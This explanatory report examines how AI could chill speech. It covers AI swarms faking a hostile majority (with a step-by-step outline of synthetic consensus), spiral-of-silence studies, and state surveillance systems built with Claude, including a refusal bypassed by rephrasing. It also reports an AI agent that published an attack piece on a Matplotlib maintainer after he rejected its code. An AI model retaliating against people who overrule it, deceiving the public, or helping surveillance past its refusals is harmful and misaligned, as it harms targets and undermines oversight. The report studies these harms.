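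The number of attacks matters too. Most of the Wikipedia editors in the toxic-comment group had received only one toxic comment, but AI could send someone hundreds. The effect of hundreds can't be estimated by multiplying 1.2 lost days by the number of comments. Each extra insult might do less harm as the target gets used to them, or hundreds together might do far more because they look like an organised campaign. The Wikipedia results can't show which is more likely.

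The attack also has to reach its target. On Twitter, the browser extension typically hid a toxic post about 0.4 seconds after it loaded, often before the user had scrolled down to it. A similar filter could protect people from much crude abuse, however easily AI produces it. It would probably be worse at catching a polite message that mentions the target's employer and her children's school. A language model can write a different such message for every target, and researchers who rely on toxicity scores to find attacks could miss these messages too.

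AI could also change who gets attacked, because a program can insult every newcomer to a site, which would exhaust a person. Smirnov and colleagues simulated a campaign in which all new editors of the English Wikipedia receive a toxic comment after each of their first two edits, and the number of active editors fell substantially. This result depends on the assumptions that toxic comments caused the higher rate of leaving in the real data and that newcomers who make good edits would react like those who were actually insulted.

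The Saudi results on onlookers may be the hardest to apply to AI-driven attacks, because they came from a government that imprisoned a few dozen famous people and left most of their followers alone. If AI makes it easy to threaten the followers too, they have a good reason to raise their estimate of p, and they may behave more like Li Ying's followers. Backlash also seems less likely when nobody knows who is responsible. Pan and Siegel expected it mainly where repression is visible, and an attacker who hides behind AI-run accounts gives onlookers nobody in particular to be angry with.

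## AI swarms and the appearance of a hostile majority

An attacker with enough AI-run accounts could also have them pose as onlookers, so that a speaker believes almost everyone around her disagrees. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) warns that AI is making this kind of deception cheap. It is a policy article and reports no new experiment. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa.

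An AI swarm is a group of AI-run accounts that coordinate and adapt with little human direction. In the *Science* definition, the accounts also keep lasting identities and memories and can work on several platforms. Investigators often catch fake accounts because they behave too much alike, but a language model can give each account its own slang, interests and posting hours.

### How a swarm could fake agreement

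Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to create a synthetic consensus. They describe the parts of the process at different points in the article. Put in order, it would go roughly like this:

1. An operator creates thousands of personas with realistic photographs, and they join online communities as ordinary members.
2. Software maps who talks to whom and works out what each community believes.
3. The accounts post the same claim in communities that have little contact with each other, phrase it to suit each one, and like the posts that support it.
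4. They record how people react, drop the versions that fall flat and spread the ones that work.
5. Real users see apparently unconnected people agreeing, conclude that the view is common, and may adopt it or repeat it.

The last step works because the accounts look independent. If ten people who have never met all say that a restaurant made them ill, that is much stronger evidence than one person saying it ten times. A swarm lets one person make the same claim through ten accounts that seem to belong to unrelated people.

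### How a swarm could drive people out

Schroeder and colleagues treat harassment as a separate danger. Thousands of personas posing as angry ordinary people could send tailored abuse to a politician, dissident or journalist and adjust it according to the target's responses. The researchers write that by the time a platform's staff discover the critics are fake, "targets may have withdrawn from public life".

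They also expect some people to go quiet without being attacked. Users who learn that much of what they read may be machine-written could stop trusting each other and retreat into private groups. Some operators might welcome exposure because it spreads this distrust. Since these users would withdraw out of distrust rather than fear, this is closer to flooding than to a chilling effect.

The article gives harassment one paragraph, which cites no study. Its recommendations also focus more on persuasion. It calls for AI developers to put their models through standard persuasion tests but proposes no equivalent test for harassment. It does recognise that requiring real names, which would deter bots, could itself silence people because it would endanger dissidents who rely on anonymity.

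### Experiments, observed operations and forecasts

The authors call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". The table sorts their main claims by the kind of evidence that supports them.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI-written text can shift firmly held beliefs, and people can rate AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human ones | Experiments |
| In Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | Observed operation |
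| A pro-Russian network copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI models will absorb them | Observed operation, with the purpose inferred |
| Thousands of AI personas will coordinate, test messages on a huge scale and create a synthetic consensus | Forecast |
| Swarms will drive their targets out of public life | Forecast |

The 2016 operation is the only one in the table whose effect on the public has been measured, and researchers detected none. Schroeder and colleagues reply that its human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. This is plausible, but very few people saw most of the operation's posts, and AI would have to solve that problem too.

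AI personas have already taken part in a real community, so that part of the forecast is feasible. Researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, in an experiment they later discontinued. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the accounts' comments and finds that they used invented identities to gain authority in the discussions. But these accounts were meant to change minds, and an analysis of their comments can't show whether other members spoke less.

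### Adopting a view or hiding one's own

A person who sees a fake majority may be persuaded by it, or she may keep her own view but stop voicing it, which is a chilling effect. Either way, she stops posting opposing views, so a researcher who reads only the posts can't tell which has happened.

She might also publicly agree with a view she privately rejects, as Penney's account of chilling predicts. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users, interviewed 20, and counted both silence and this kind of adjustment as self-censorship. People who felt less support from their audience were less likely to express their opinions, and those who did speak often shifted what they said towards the group's norms. A swarm would try to fake this sense of support, though the survey can't prove that losing it causes people to stay silent.

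In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 people at Heidelberg University responded to six statements about economic policy before and after seeing three bots agree on a different answer. The instructions identified them as bots, but participants still moved an average of 22.9% of the way towards the bots' position. No group repeated the questions without bots, so some of that movement may have come from answering a second time, with half as much time to respond. The result also doesn't show whether participants changed their minds or only their answers. Everyone had to answer, so nobody could react by staying silent.

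### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. She argued that people fear social isolation, so they keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining or losing support. Those who think they are in the minority speak less, which makes their view seem rarer than it is, and more of its supporters fall silent. This can hide a majority view, as in the earlier example where a majority of 60 looked like a minority. Noelle-Neumann expected the process mainly on morally charged subjects, and she allowed for a "hard core" of people who keep talking regardless.

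The theory fits the definition of a chilling effect if isolation counts as one of the consequences people fear. It also explains why an attacker might not need threats, since a user who sees forty polite accounts disagree with her may decide that speaking up isn't worth the effort or the risk.

*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The average correlation between how much support people thought their opinion had and their expression of it was 0.10, which means that perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in speaking out.

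Suppose half of a population feels it is in the majority, the other half feels outnumbered, and half of the whole population speaks. A correlation of 0.10 then means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered. This difference is little help in predicting what any one person will do, but among a million people who feel outnumbered it would mean 100,000 fewer speakers than among a million who feel supported.

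The relationship was no weaker online than offline. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them personally. In the same example, 67% of people who felt supported would speak, compared with 33% of those who felt outnumbered. Strangers' accounts are probably less able to silence people than neighbours are. Lasting identities are one of the more worrying parts of the *Science* definition because a persona that has spent a year in a local parents' group might have an influence closer to a neighbour's.

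Most of this research is poorly suited to detecting a spiral, because a spiral develops over time. Matthes notes in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies have tested this. His own three-wave survey about unemployment supported the theory.

More recently, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked members of twelve political forums on Reddit how likely they were to share their opinions on subjects such as abortion and military spending. The final sample was only 58 people, who gave 439 answers. Participants said they would probably share their view in 47.2% of answers when they thought most of the forum agreed with them, compared with 27.9% when they thought it did not.

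Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 72.1% of views would go unspoken when people felt outnumbered. But 52.8% would go unspoken even when people felt supported, so feeling outnumbered was associated with a difference of about 19 percentage points. These answers describe what people expected to do in an imagined discussion. Feeling outnumbered deterred people less in forums that members considered diverse, and people were less likely to share minority views where moderators removed more posts. Heavier moderation might therefore remove some fake accounts while making real dissenters more cautious, although the survey can't show that moderation caused people to share less.

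### A simulation in which a few bots tip the balance

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated the spiral of silence in a social network and added bots. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, later reused the rules for the simulated people, known as agents:

- Each agent holds one of two opinions and never changes it. About half of the agents hold each opinion.
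- Each agent has a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, which represents its willingness to self-censor.
- Each agent also has a level of confidence, and it speaks only when its confidence is above its threshold.
- In every round, the agent looks at its connections in the network and counts only those that are speaking. Silent ones have no influence.

If S of those connections support the agent's opinion and O oppose it, the agent adds this amount to a running score, which cannot fall below 0:

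(S − O) / (S + O)

The model converts the score, s, into a confidence level between 0 and 1. A formula that does this is

confidence = 2 / (1 + e^(−s)) − 1

For example, an agent with a threshold of 0.30 and a score of 0.80 has a confidence of 0.38, so it speaks. Three of its connections agree with it and three disagree, so its score stays the same. Then two bots join the opposing side. The calculation becomes (3 − 5) / (3 + 5) = −0.25, which lowers the agent's score to 0.55 and its confidence to 0.27, so it goes silent. Connected agents that share its opinion now hear one fewer supporter, which may silence some of them too.

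In Ross and colleagues' model, no agent ever changes its opinion, so the model includes chilling but not persuasion. They found that bots making up 2% to 4% of a network, or 20 to 40 bots in a network of 1,000 accounts, could be enough to tip the visible balance of opinion in two out of three cases.

The bots' effect is smaller than "two out of three" may suggest, because two equal sides should each come to dominate about half the time without any bots. If the figure refers to all runs of the simulation, the bots raised their side's chance of winning from about 50% to 67%. The effect also depended on how densely connected the network was and where the bots sat in it. The best-connected agent's opinion won 60–70% of the time, so a new fake account with no followers would probably have much less influence than a popular one.

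Cabrera and colleagues, whose simulations had no bots, found that their model was more sensitive to the assumption of an even split than to any other they tested. Once a side had less than about 30% of the agents, almost none of its members kept speaking. A few bots might therefore decide a close contest, but a swarm promoting a view that only 20% of people hold would presumably need far more accounts.

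Minority opinions survived better in networks of many small communities with few links between them. By this logic, a swarm has a harder task when people move to small groups, because it has to infiltrate each group separately, though AI could make that easier. Schroeder and colleagues mention this move as a trend that may reduce some of the harm.

### Reconciling the simulation with the surveys

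The simulated agents are much easier to silence than the people in the surveys. If an agent's connections stay at 51 against and 49 in favour, its score falls by 0.02 every round. Scores start between 0 and 1, so even the most confident agent reaches zero and goes silent within 50 rounds. In the model, any lasting majority against an agent eventually silences it, whereas real people can often live with disagreement. In the Reddit survey, people said they would probably share more than a quarter of the minority views.

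A calculation with the survey correlation gives a more modest result. Suppose 500 people hold each of two opinions and half of each group speaks, giving 250 voices per side. An attacker then adds 40 bots to one side, making the balance 290 to 250. If everyone notices and responds as strongly as a correlation of 0.10 implies, 55% of the people on the apparently larger side now speak, compared with 45% on the other. Counting the bots, the balance becomes 315 to 225.

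The outnumbered side has fallen from half of the voices to 42%, but 225 of its 250 speakers are still talking. The process stops there unless people become more reluctant to speak as the gap widens. With the correlation of 0.34, the outnumbered side would keep 165 speakers and about 31% of the voices, a much more serious distortion. Both versions probably overstate the effect of 40 bots, because few people would notice a lead of 290 to 250 and both calculations assume the whole correlation is causal.

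The simulation shows how a small number of bots could silence people without changing their minds, but its 2–4% threshold is a poor guide to how many bots this would take on a real platform. The survey evidence suggests that a fake majority would silence some opponents. To silence most of them, an attacker would probably need to frighten them more, for example with threats, or infiltrate groups whose approval they value.

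### Experiments with AI-generated comments

Few experiments so far have shown people AI-generated comments and then measured whether they speak. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) comes closest. Each participant spent ten minutes alone on a copy of a platform like X, where 30 AI agents had been debating universal basic income. The agents were emotional and confrontational for some participants, and measured and open about their doubts for others.

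People wrote an average of 0.28 comments on the confrontational version and 0.77 on the moderate one, while their opinions did not shift significantly. Less speech without a clear change of opinion would fit a chilling effect. But the confrontational agents had already written more than three times as many comments as the moderate ones, so participants may have felt they had less to add. The agents also posted nothing new during the ten minutes, so participants could not get angry replies to their comments. The sample was small, and its exact size is unclear. Donkers and Ziegler report 122 participants, but their total of 946 interactions, at an average of 6.91 per person, implies about 137.

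They also varied the balance of opinion, so that some participants saw 70% of posts in favour of basic income and others saw 70% against. This is closer to a fake majority, and it had no significant effect on commenting. However, the analysis did not separate participants who agreed with the majority from those who disagreed. For an opponent of basic income, a feed with mostly negative posts about it was a friendly one. A better test would record each person's opinion, show them equally polite posts that mostly support or mostly oppose it, and then ask for their opinion again in private.

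Other recent studies show that AI accounts can affect participation without being hostile, and not always in the same direction:

- *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot increased the variety of arguments even when people knew it was an AI.
- On the Chinese platform Weibo, AI-written comments drew more engagement to users' posts but did not get users to post more overall, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025).
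- Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards did not make people more active, and those that bots said they had given by lottery could make people less active.

The share of AI accounts in a group may also matter in ways that the bot simulation does not capture. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents described abstract shapes to each other. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, its members agreed 8% more strongly than all-human groups did, because the agents adapted to the people's language. At intermediate proportions, neither side fully adapted, which disrupted agreement. However, nobody had told these agents to push a particular answer, whereas the operator of a malicious swarm would.

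Schroeder and colleagues recommend using simulated swarms to test detection systems, which makes sense because the behaviour being studied is the swarm's own. It is harder to replace human participants with simulations of the people a swarm might silence. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55–65% of AI agents with private objections went along with the group, but they had been instructed to share their thoughts "while fitting in". *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with AI copies that had the same starting opinions and read the same three messages. The copies were poor at reproducing how the people's opinions changed, and there is little reason to trust them more to predict whether those people would have spoken.

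## An AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer

The best-known real case of AI harassment so far involved one AI persona, rather than the thousands that Schroeder and colleagues forecast. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh by name because he had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes proposed by outsiders to accept. He described the attack in four blog posts, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

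### The rejected code and the article

Volunteers were already struggling to review all the poor code people were producing with AI tools, so Matplotlib required that a human who understood each change take part. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed replacing one numerical function with a faster one. By its own measurement, the change cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a running joke among users of the agent software OpenClaw.

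Shambaugh closed the request. He had found the possible improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took longer than making the change would have.

The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made similar speed improvements. It published an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and attributed the rejection to insecurity and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom". It also posted a link under the closed request, where Shambaugh and other developers would see it. According to Shambaugh, the article presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

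A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and included "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh backed down, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and record future incidents to support a case for "AI contributor rights". It later posted an apology but left the original article online.

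### Whether anyone ordered it

Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. In a statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told the agent to keep a blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it to "act more professional".

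The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The version the operator shared described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back, never stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. It contained no mention of attacking people and none of the tricks users normally need to get around a model's safety training.

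Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instructions to do so | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours, and its long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them | The operator could have sent it a message at any point |
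| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and may have made up the statement | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd behaviour for a troll |
| A person posed as an AI | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and people often pose as agents elsewhere | The speed and style of the posts suggest a machine |

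The odds are one man's judgement, and the public record offers little further evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists six reports, but four are Shambaugh's own posts, and the entry identifies neither the operator nor the language model. The activity log is good evidence that software wrote the article, which appeared eight hours into the 59-hour run. It is much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because an agent following a one-line order to retaliate would have left the same log. The agent's own explanations don't settle the question either. The Shamblog quotes a confused comment in which the agent referred to guidance from its operator, and Shambaugh says the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

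### A target who answered back

Shambaugh published his reply the day after the article's date. He described himself as "uniquely well-prepared". He recognised straight away that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear that an obsessed stranger might come to his house. This lowers H, the harm he could expect, in the rule for deciding whether to speak. He had already removed his details from data brokers' websites and frozen his credit reports, and he had hours to spare for writing.

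The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers discussed the change further and decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected it even if a human had submitted it.

The agent's attack worked better on readers than on Shambaugh. By his rough estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article and not to his account. Some of those commenters probably favoured AI contributions already. Still, the attack seems to have won over some readers and did not quiet Shambaugh, which makes it closer to persuasion than to chilling.

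The attack also led to a second set of falsehoods when Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site later retracted the article. Shambaugh could get a correction from Ars Technica because it had named staff and a reputation to protect, but he had no such leverage over an anonymous agent.

### Whether other maintainers will hesitate

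A chilling effect can deter people from any lawful activity, including rejecting a stranger's code. Maintainers may be easier to deter than the dissidents and journalists in earlier cases, because a volunteer gains little from rejecting any one request. In the earlier example, where the benefit B was 10 and the harm H was 100, a person stopped speaking once the chance of an attack passed 10%. If B is only 1 for a maintainer and H is still 100, she stops rejecting requests once that chance passes 1%.

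She could also avoid trouble quietly by leaving the request for a colleague, closing it without giving a reason, or accepting a small change she would rather have refused. Nobody outside the project would know why. A clear rule helps because she can point to the project's policy instead of her own opinion, but Shambaugh had such a rule and the agent still attacked him personally.

So far there is no good evidence that maintainers have changed their conduct out of fear of an attack like this one. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement came before the attack, so it was not a response to it. The volunteers who run RubyGems, which distributes software written in Ruby, did suspend new sign-ups for about four days in May 2026. But Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026) attributes this to a swarm of agents that had uploaded hundreds of junk packages, and nothing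 suggests that the volunteers feared for their reputations.

Most open-source projects keep a public record of every request and its outcome. Researchers could use these records to compare how often maintainers rejected code from accounts that were obviously agents before and after February 2026, with requests from humans as the matched group. The comparison would be rough, because agents were becoming more common and more capable during the same months. A fall in rejections might only mean that their code had improved.

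### The search for a second case

In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. The post's only example was Shambaugh's case, which was nine months old by then.

That suggests well-documented cases were still scarce, but not that harassment by agents was rare. Shambaugh could tell that an AI had attacked him because the agent openly said it was one. Other targets often can't tell, and those who give up are unlikely to publish a four-part investigation as Shambaugh did.

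A comment under Shambaugh's last post describes something closer to a chilling effect. The commenter wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had shut down entire accounts because dealing with the bots was so much work. Nobody has verified this, and simple scripts could have done it without a language model.

In the nearest confirmed incidents, AI agents used deception but did not try to intimidate anyone. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators, using a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". In another incident, agents in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

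### A smear campaign led by a few people

The attacks on José Rubén Zamora, a Guatemalan newspaper editor, are a useful comparison because people led them. Zamora founded elPeriódico, which was known for investigating corruption. Police arrested him in July 2022, and the paper closed in May 2023 under legal and financial pressure.

Harald Waxenecker studied the campaign against Zamora and his family on X. Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of a hate campaign* summarises his main finding that a small number of voices led a structured smear campaign. Its headline calls them "a few powerful actors" who set out to present journalism as a crime. The Spanish version, *Anatomía de una campaña de odio*, adds that the same group of accounts designed the strategy. Many other accounts may still have taken part by repeating the smears.

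Like Shambaugh, Zamora has continued to speak publicly. In October 2026 he expanded a complaint to prosecutors about threats against his family that he blames on a digital harassment network, according to Prensa Libre's *Jose Rubén Zamora amplía denuncia por amenazas contra su familia* (2026). In an interview the same week, eP Investiga's *José Rubén Zamora*, he asked investigators to look for links between anonymous accounts and said they should not wait for another person to be murdered. The network's existence is his allegation. Waxenecker found that a few accounts led the smears, but this does not establish who is behind the anonymous threats.

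### What limits harassment, and what AI makes cheaper

AI has clearly reduced the labour involved. The Chinese police group that American prosecutors described in 2023 worked in shifts of four to ten officers. Rathbun's operator sent messages of five to ten words, if the statement is true. Within about two hours of submitting its code, the agent had researched a stranger and published a tailored attack on him.

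One person can also run many agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled all the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of 88 agents each. If each agent could produce an article like Rathbun's every two hours, the owner of 88 could publish over 1,000 a day. The real capacity was probably far lower. A researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, so many of the 88 may never have done anything.

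But the campaign against Zamora apparently did not need many people. If a few accounts can design and lead a smear campaign, cheaper labour saves their owners little. The accounts' advantage was their power, and AI can't easily give a new account an established following, though a swarm of AI accounts might try to fake one. Most people who heard of Rathbun's article probably did so because Shambaugh and then journalists wrote about it.

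Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask ChatGPT to review his job application, and that the chatbot would find the article and treat it as fact. A person would seldom find an obscure blog, but software routinely searches such pages. This would make a smear that few people read more harmful, and it gives potential targets a reason to fear one.

Of the limits on such attacks, AI does least to remove the need for state power. An accusation of crime is far more frightening to an editor whom the authorities have already jailed than to a software engineer who is in no danger of arrest for closing a pull request. Language models can write the accusation and perhaps the legal complaint, but a prosecutor still has to act on it. The cases so far therefore suggest that AI will mostly increase the number of ordinary people who face attacks, by raising p for those whom nobody would previously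 have taken the time to smear, while the worst harms will still depend on who backs the attacker.

### Harassment that nobody intended

If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the attack had no malicious user, only a careless operator and an agent with a file of instructions to push back and permission to publish whatever it wrote. A threat model that starts from people who want to harass someone would miss this case. But a maintainer deciding whether to reject the next request has the same reason to worry whether or not someone intended the attack.

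*No One to Blame* (2026) applies 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, to find features of the system that leave nobody accountable for what it does. The paper describes the attack as autonomous, though Shambaugh himself put the probability of that at 75%.

Companies' public reporting is organised around people with bad intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by "threat actors" in seven areas, from cyber operations to weapons, and harassment is not one of them. A report on misuse can reasonably leave out accidents, but then someone has to look for them elsewhere.

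Reading the operator's instructions would not have revealed much, because a message like "You respond, dont ask me" is unremarkable. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing, and no company monitors agents that run on downloaded models. Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable for their agents and allow others to trace an agent to its owner. A simpler safeguard would be to require a person's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named individual. The operator would then have been shown the article before it reached Shambaugh.

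## Surveillance systems built with Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers operations between January and July of that year in which state-aligned groups, their contractors and spyware companies used Claude models for surveillance. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. Scott Shambaugh could answer the agent that attacked him because it had published what it found out about him, but governments usually keep their files on people secret. Officials can use these files to decide whom to threaten, arrest or recruit, and people who suspect that such files exist may hold back even if there is no file on them.

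### Tapping Mali's phone networks

The largest system was built by a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali, who worked with the state intelligence service. The consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and infers who may be meeting in secret.

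When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on its owner. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the part of the platform that writes the dossiers doesn't require one by default, and it keeps the data indefinitely.

The consultant used Claude to design the software, but not to read what the software intercepted. The finished platform runs on local computers with other language models, so the ban stopped the design work but didn't shut down the platform.

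### Files on clergy, exiles and Uyghurs

In the other cases, Claude did the work of analysts. One Chinese operation collected information on religious groups. Anthropic says a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month, but it does not explain what counts as an investigation. The term could cover anything from a full dossier to a short summary.

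The office gave Claude material in several languages and had it fill in Chinese templates. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists, followers of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) and some private citizens. Each template had spaces for scandals and for *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", anything the authorities could use as leverage. The office also collected floor plans of religious buildings.

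In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed information into a shared system in which a person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action".

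The operation against Uyghurs went furthest beyond record-keeping. Its operator, possibly a contractor for Chinese state security, wanted information about Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. Other software copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these messages into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator was particularly interested in people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the police could pressure those relatives.

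Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak, and translated the replies as they arrived. Over several days, the operator tried to recruit informants, sometimes by offering money. The operator also planned mass complaints and bot attacks against Uyghur journalists abroad, so the surveillance also supported an attempt to silence them.

In the Uyghur case, Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling, but it often helped them with surveillance software. In another Chinese case, it first refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the government,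 summoning them for questioning or monitoring them closely. The accounts in that case belonged to a cluster that was also watching Li Ying, the exiled painter whose followers Chinese police had phoned.

### What happened to the people in the files

Anthropic can see what a user asks Claude to do, but not what happens offline afterward. Its account doesn't establish whether police questioned any of the ten citizens, whether any of the 39 accounts in the Iranian case stopped posting, or whether anyone in Syria agreed to become an informant. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions of journalists and opposition figures by Malian security services, but Anthropic doesn't connect any of them to Lakana 360.

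The cases are strong evidence that governments use AI for surveillance but weak evidence about its effects. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. If he is right, many of the people in the files already assumed they were being watched, and cheaper surveillance may not change what they say.

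Lakana 360 is different because it covers nearly anyone with a phone. Most Malians have presumably never thought of themselves as intelligence targets, so their fear could increase more, but only if they find out about the system.

### Secret surveillance doesn't chill anyone by itself

Secret surveillance has no chilling effect on a person until she learns of it or suspects it, though it can still ruin her life by leading the police to her. Under the rule from the first section, she weighs the benefit of speaking against her own estimate of p, the chance of an attack, and that estimate can be far too low or far too high.

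Governments therefore have to choose between collecting information and frightening people. An intelligence service that wants to hear plans for a protest needs the organisers to keep using their phones, but a government that wants to prevent the protest has a reason to advertise its surveillance, and even to exaggerate it. China's internet regulator advertised its surveillance in a 2015 notice that Daymude and colleagues quote: "The cyber police are right by your side".

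Exposing a secret system can also create fear that the system itself did not. A Malian journalist who reads about Lakana 360 may stop phoning her sources, even though the platform already existed. Similarly, Li Ying lost about 200,000 followers when he told them about the police calls. Keeping quiet would have been worse in one respect, since people can't protect themselves from surveillance they don't know about.

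Researchers have studied June 2013 closely because of this gap between surveillance and awareness. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting internet communications for years when Edward Snowden's disclosures abruptly changed what the public knew about it. A sudden change in behaviour at that point could therefore reveal the effect of knowing about the surveillance.

### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures

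In the article *Chilling Effects*, which shares its title with the later book, Penney (2016) examined visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. The articles matched words that the US Department of Homeland Security listed under "terrorism" in its guide to monitoring social media. Some of the words were obviously sensitive, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", but the list also included "Nigeria" and "pirates".

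To check which topics worried people, Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they were to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3.45 for "dirty bomb" and 2.10 for "pirates".

The simplest comparison is between average monthly views before and after the disclosures. These fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or 19%. But traffic might have been rising or falling anyway, so Penney also fitted this equation, a standard tool for studying the effect of a sudden event:

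views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since June 2013

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the trend before the disclosures. The variable "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so b₂ measures a sudden jump or drop, and b₃ measures any change in the trend. The table gives the estimates for several groups of articles.

| Articles | Sudden drop in monthly views | Trend afterwards |
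|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 995,085 (34%) | No clear change |
| The same without "Hamas" | 693,617 (24%) | From 41,421 more views each month to 26,092 fewer |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concerns | 225,867 (26%) | From about 26,100 more each month to 12,000 fewer |
| 23 on domestic security | 90,921 (19%) | No clear change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 12,721 (2%, not statistically clear) | No clear change |
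| All of English Wikipedia | 1.5 billion (15%) | No clear change |

Penney removed the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza sharply increased its traffic in November 2012 and July 2014. Removing it was reasonable, since the extra readers had come for news of the wars, but the claim of a lasting effect depends on that choice, because the trend shows no statistically clear change when the article is included.

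The 24–34% drop also overstates the possible chilling effect, because traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell 15% at the same time. Subtracting that leaves a drop of roughly 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles excluding Hamas, as Penney also calculates.

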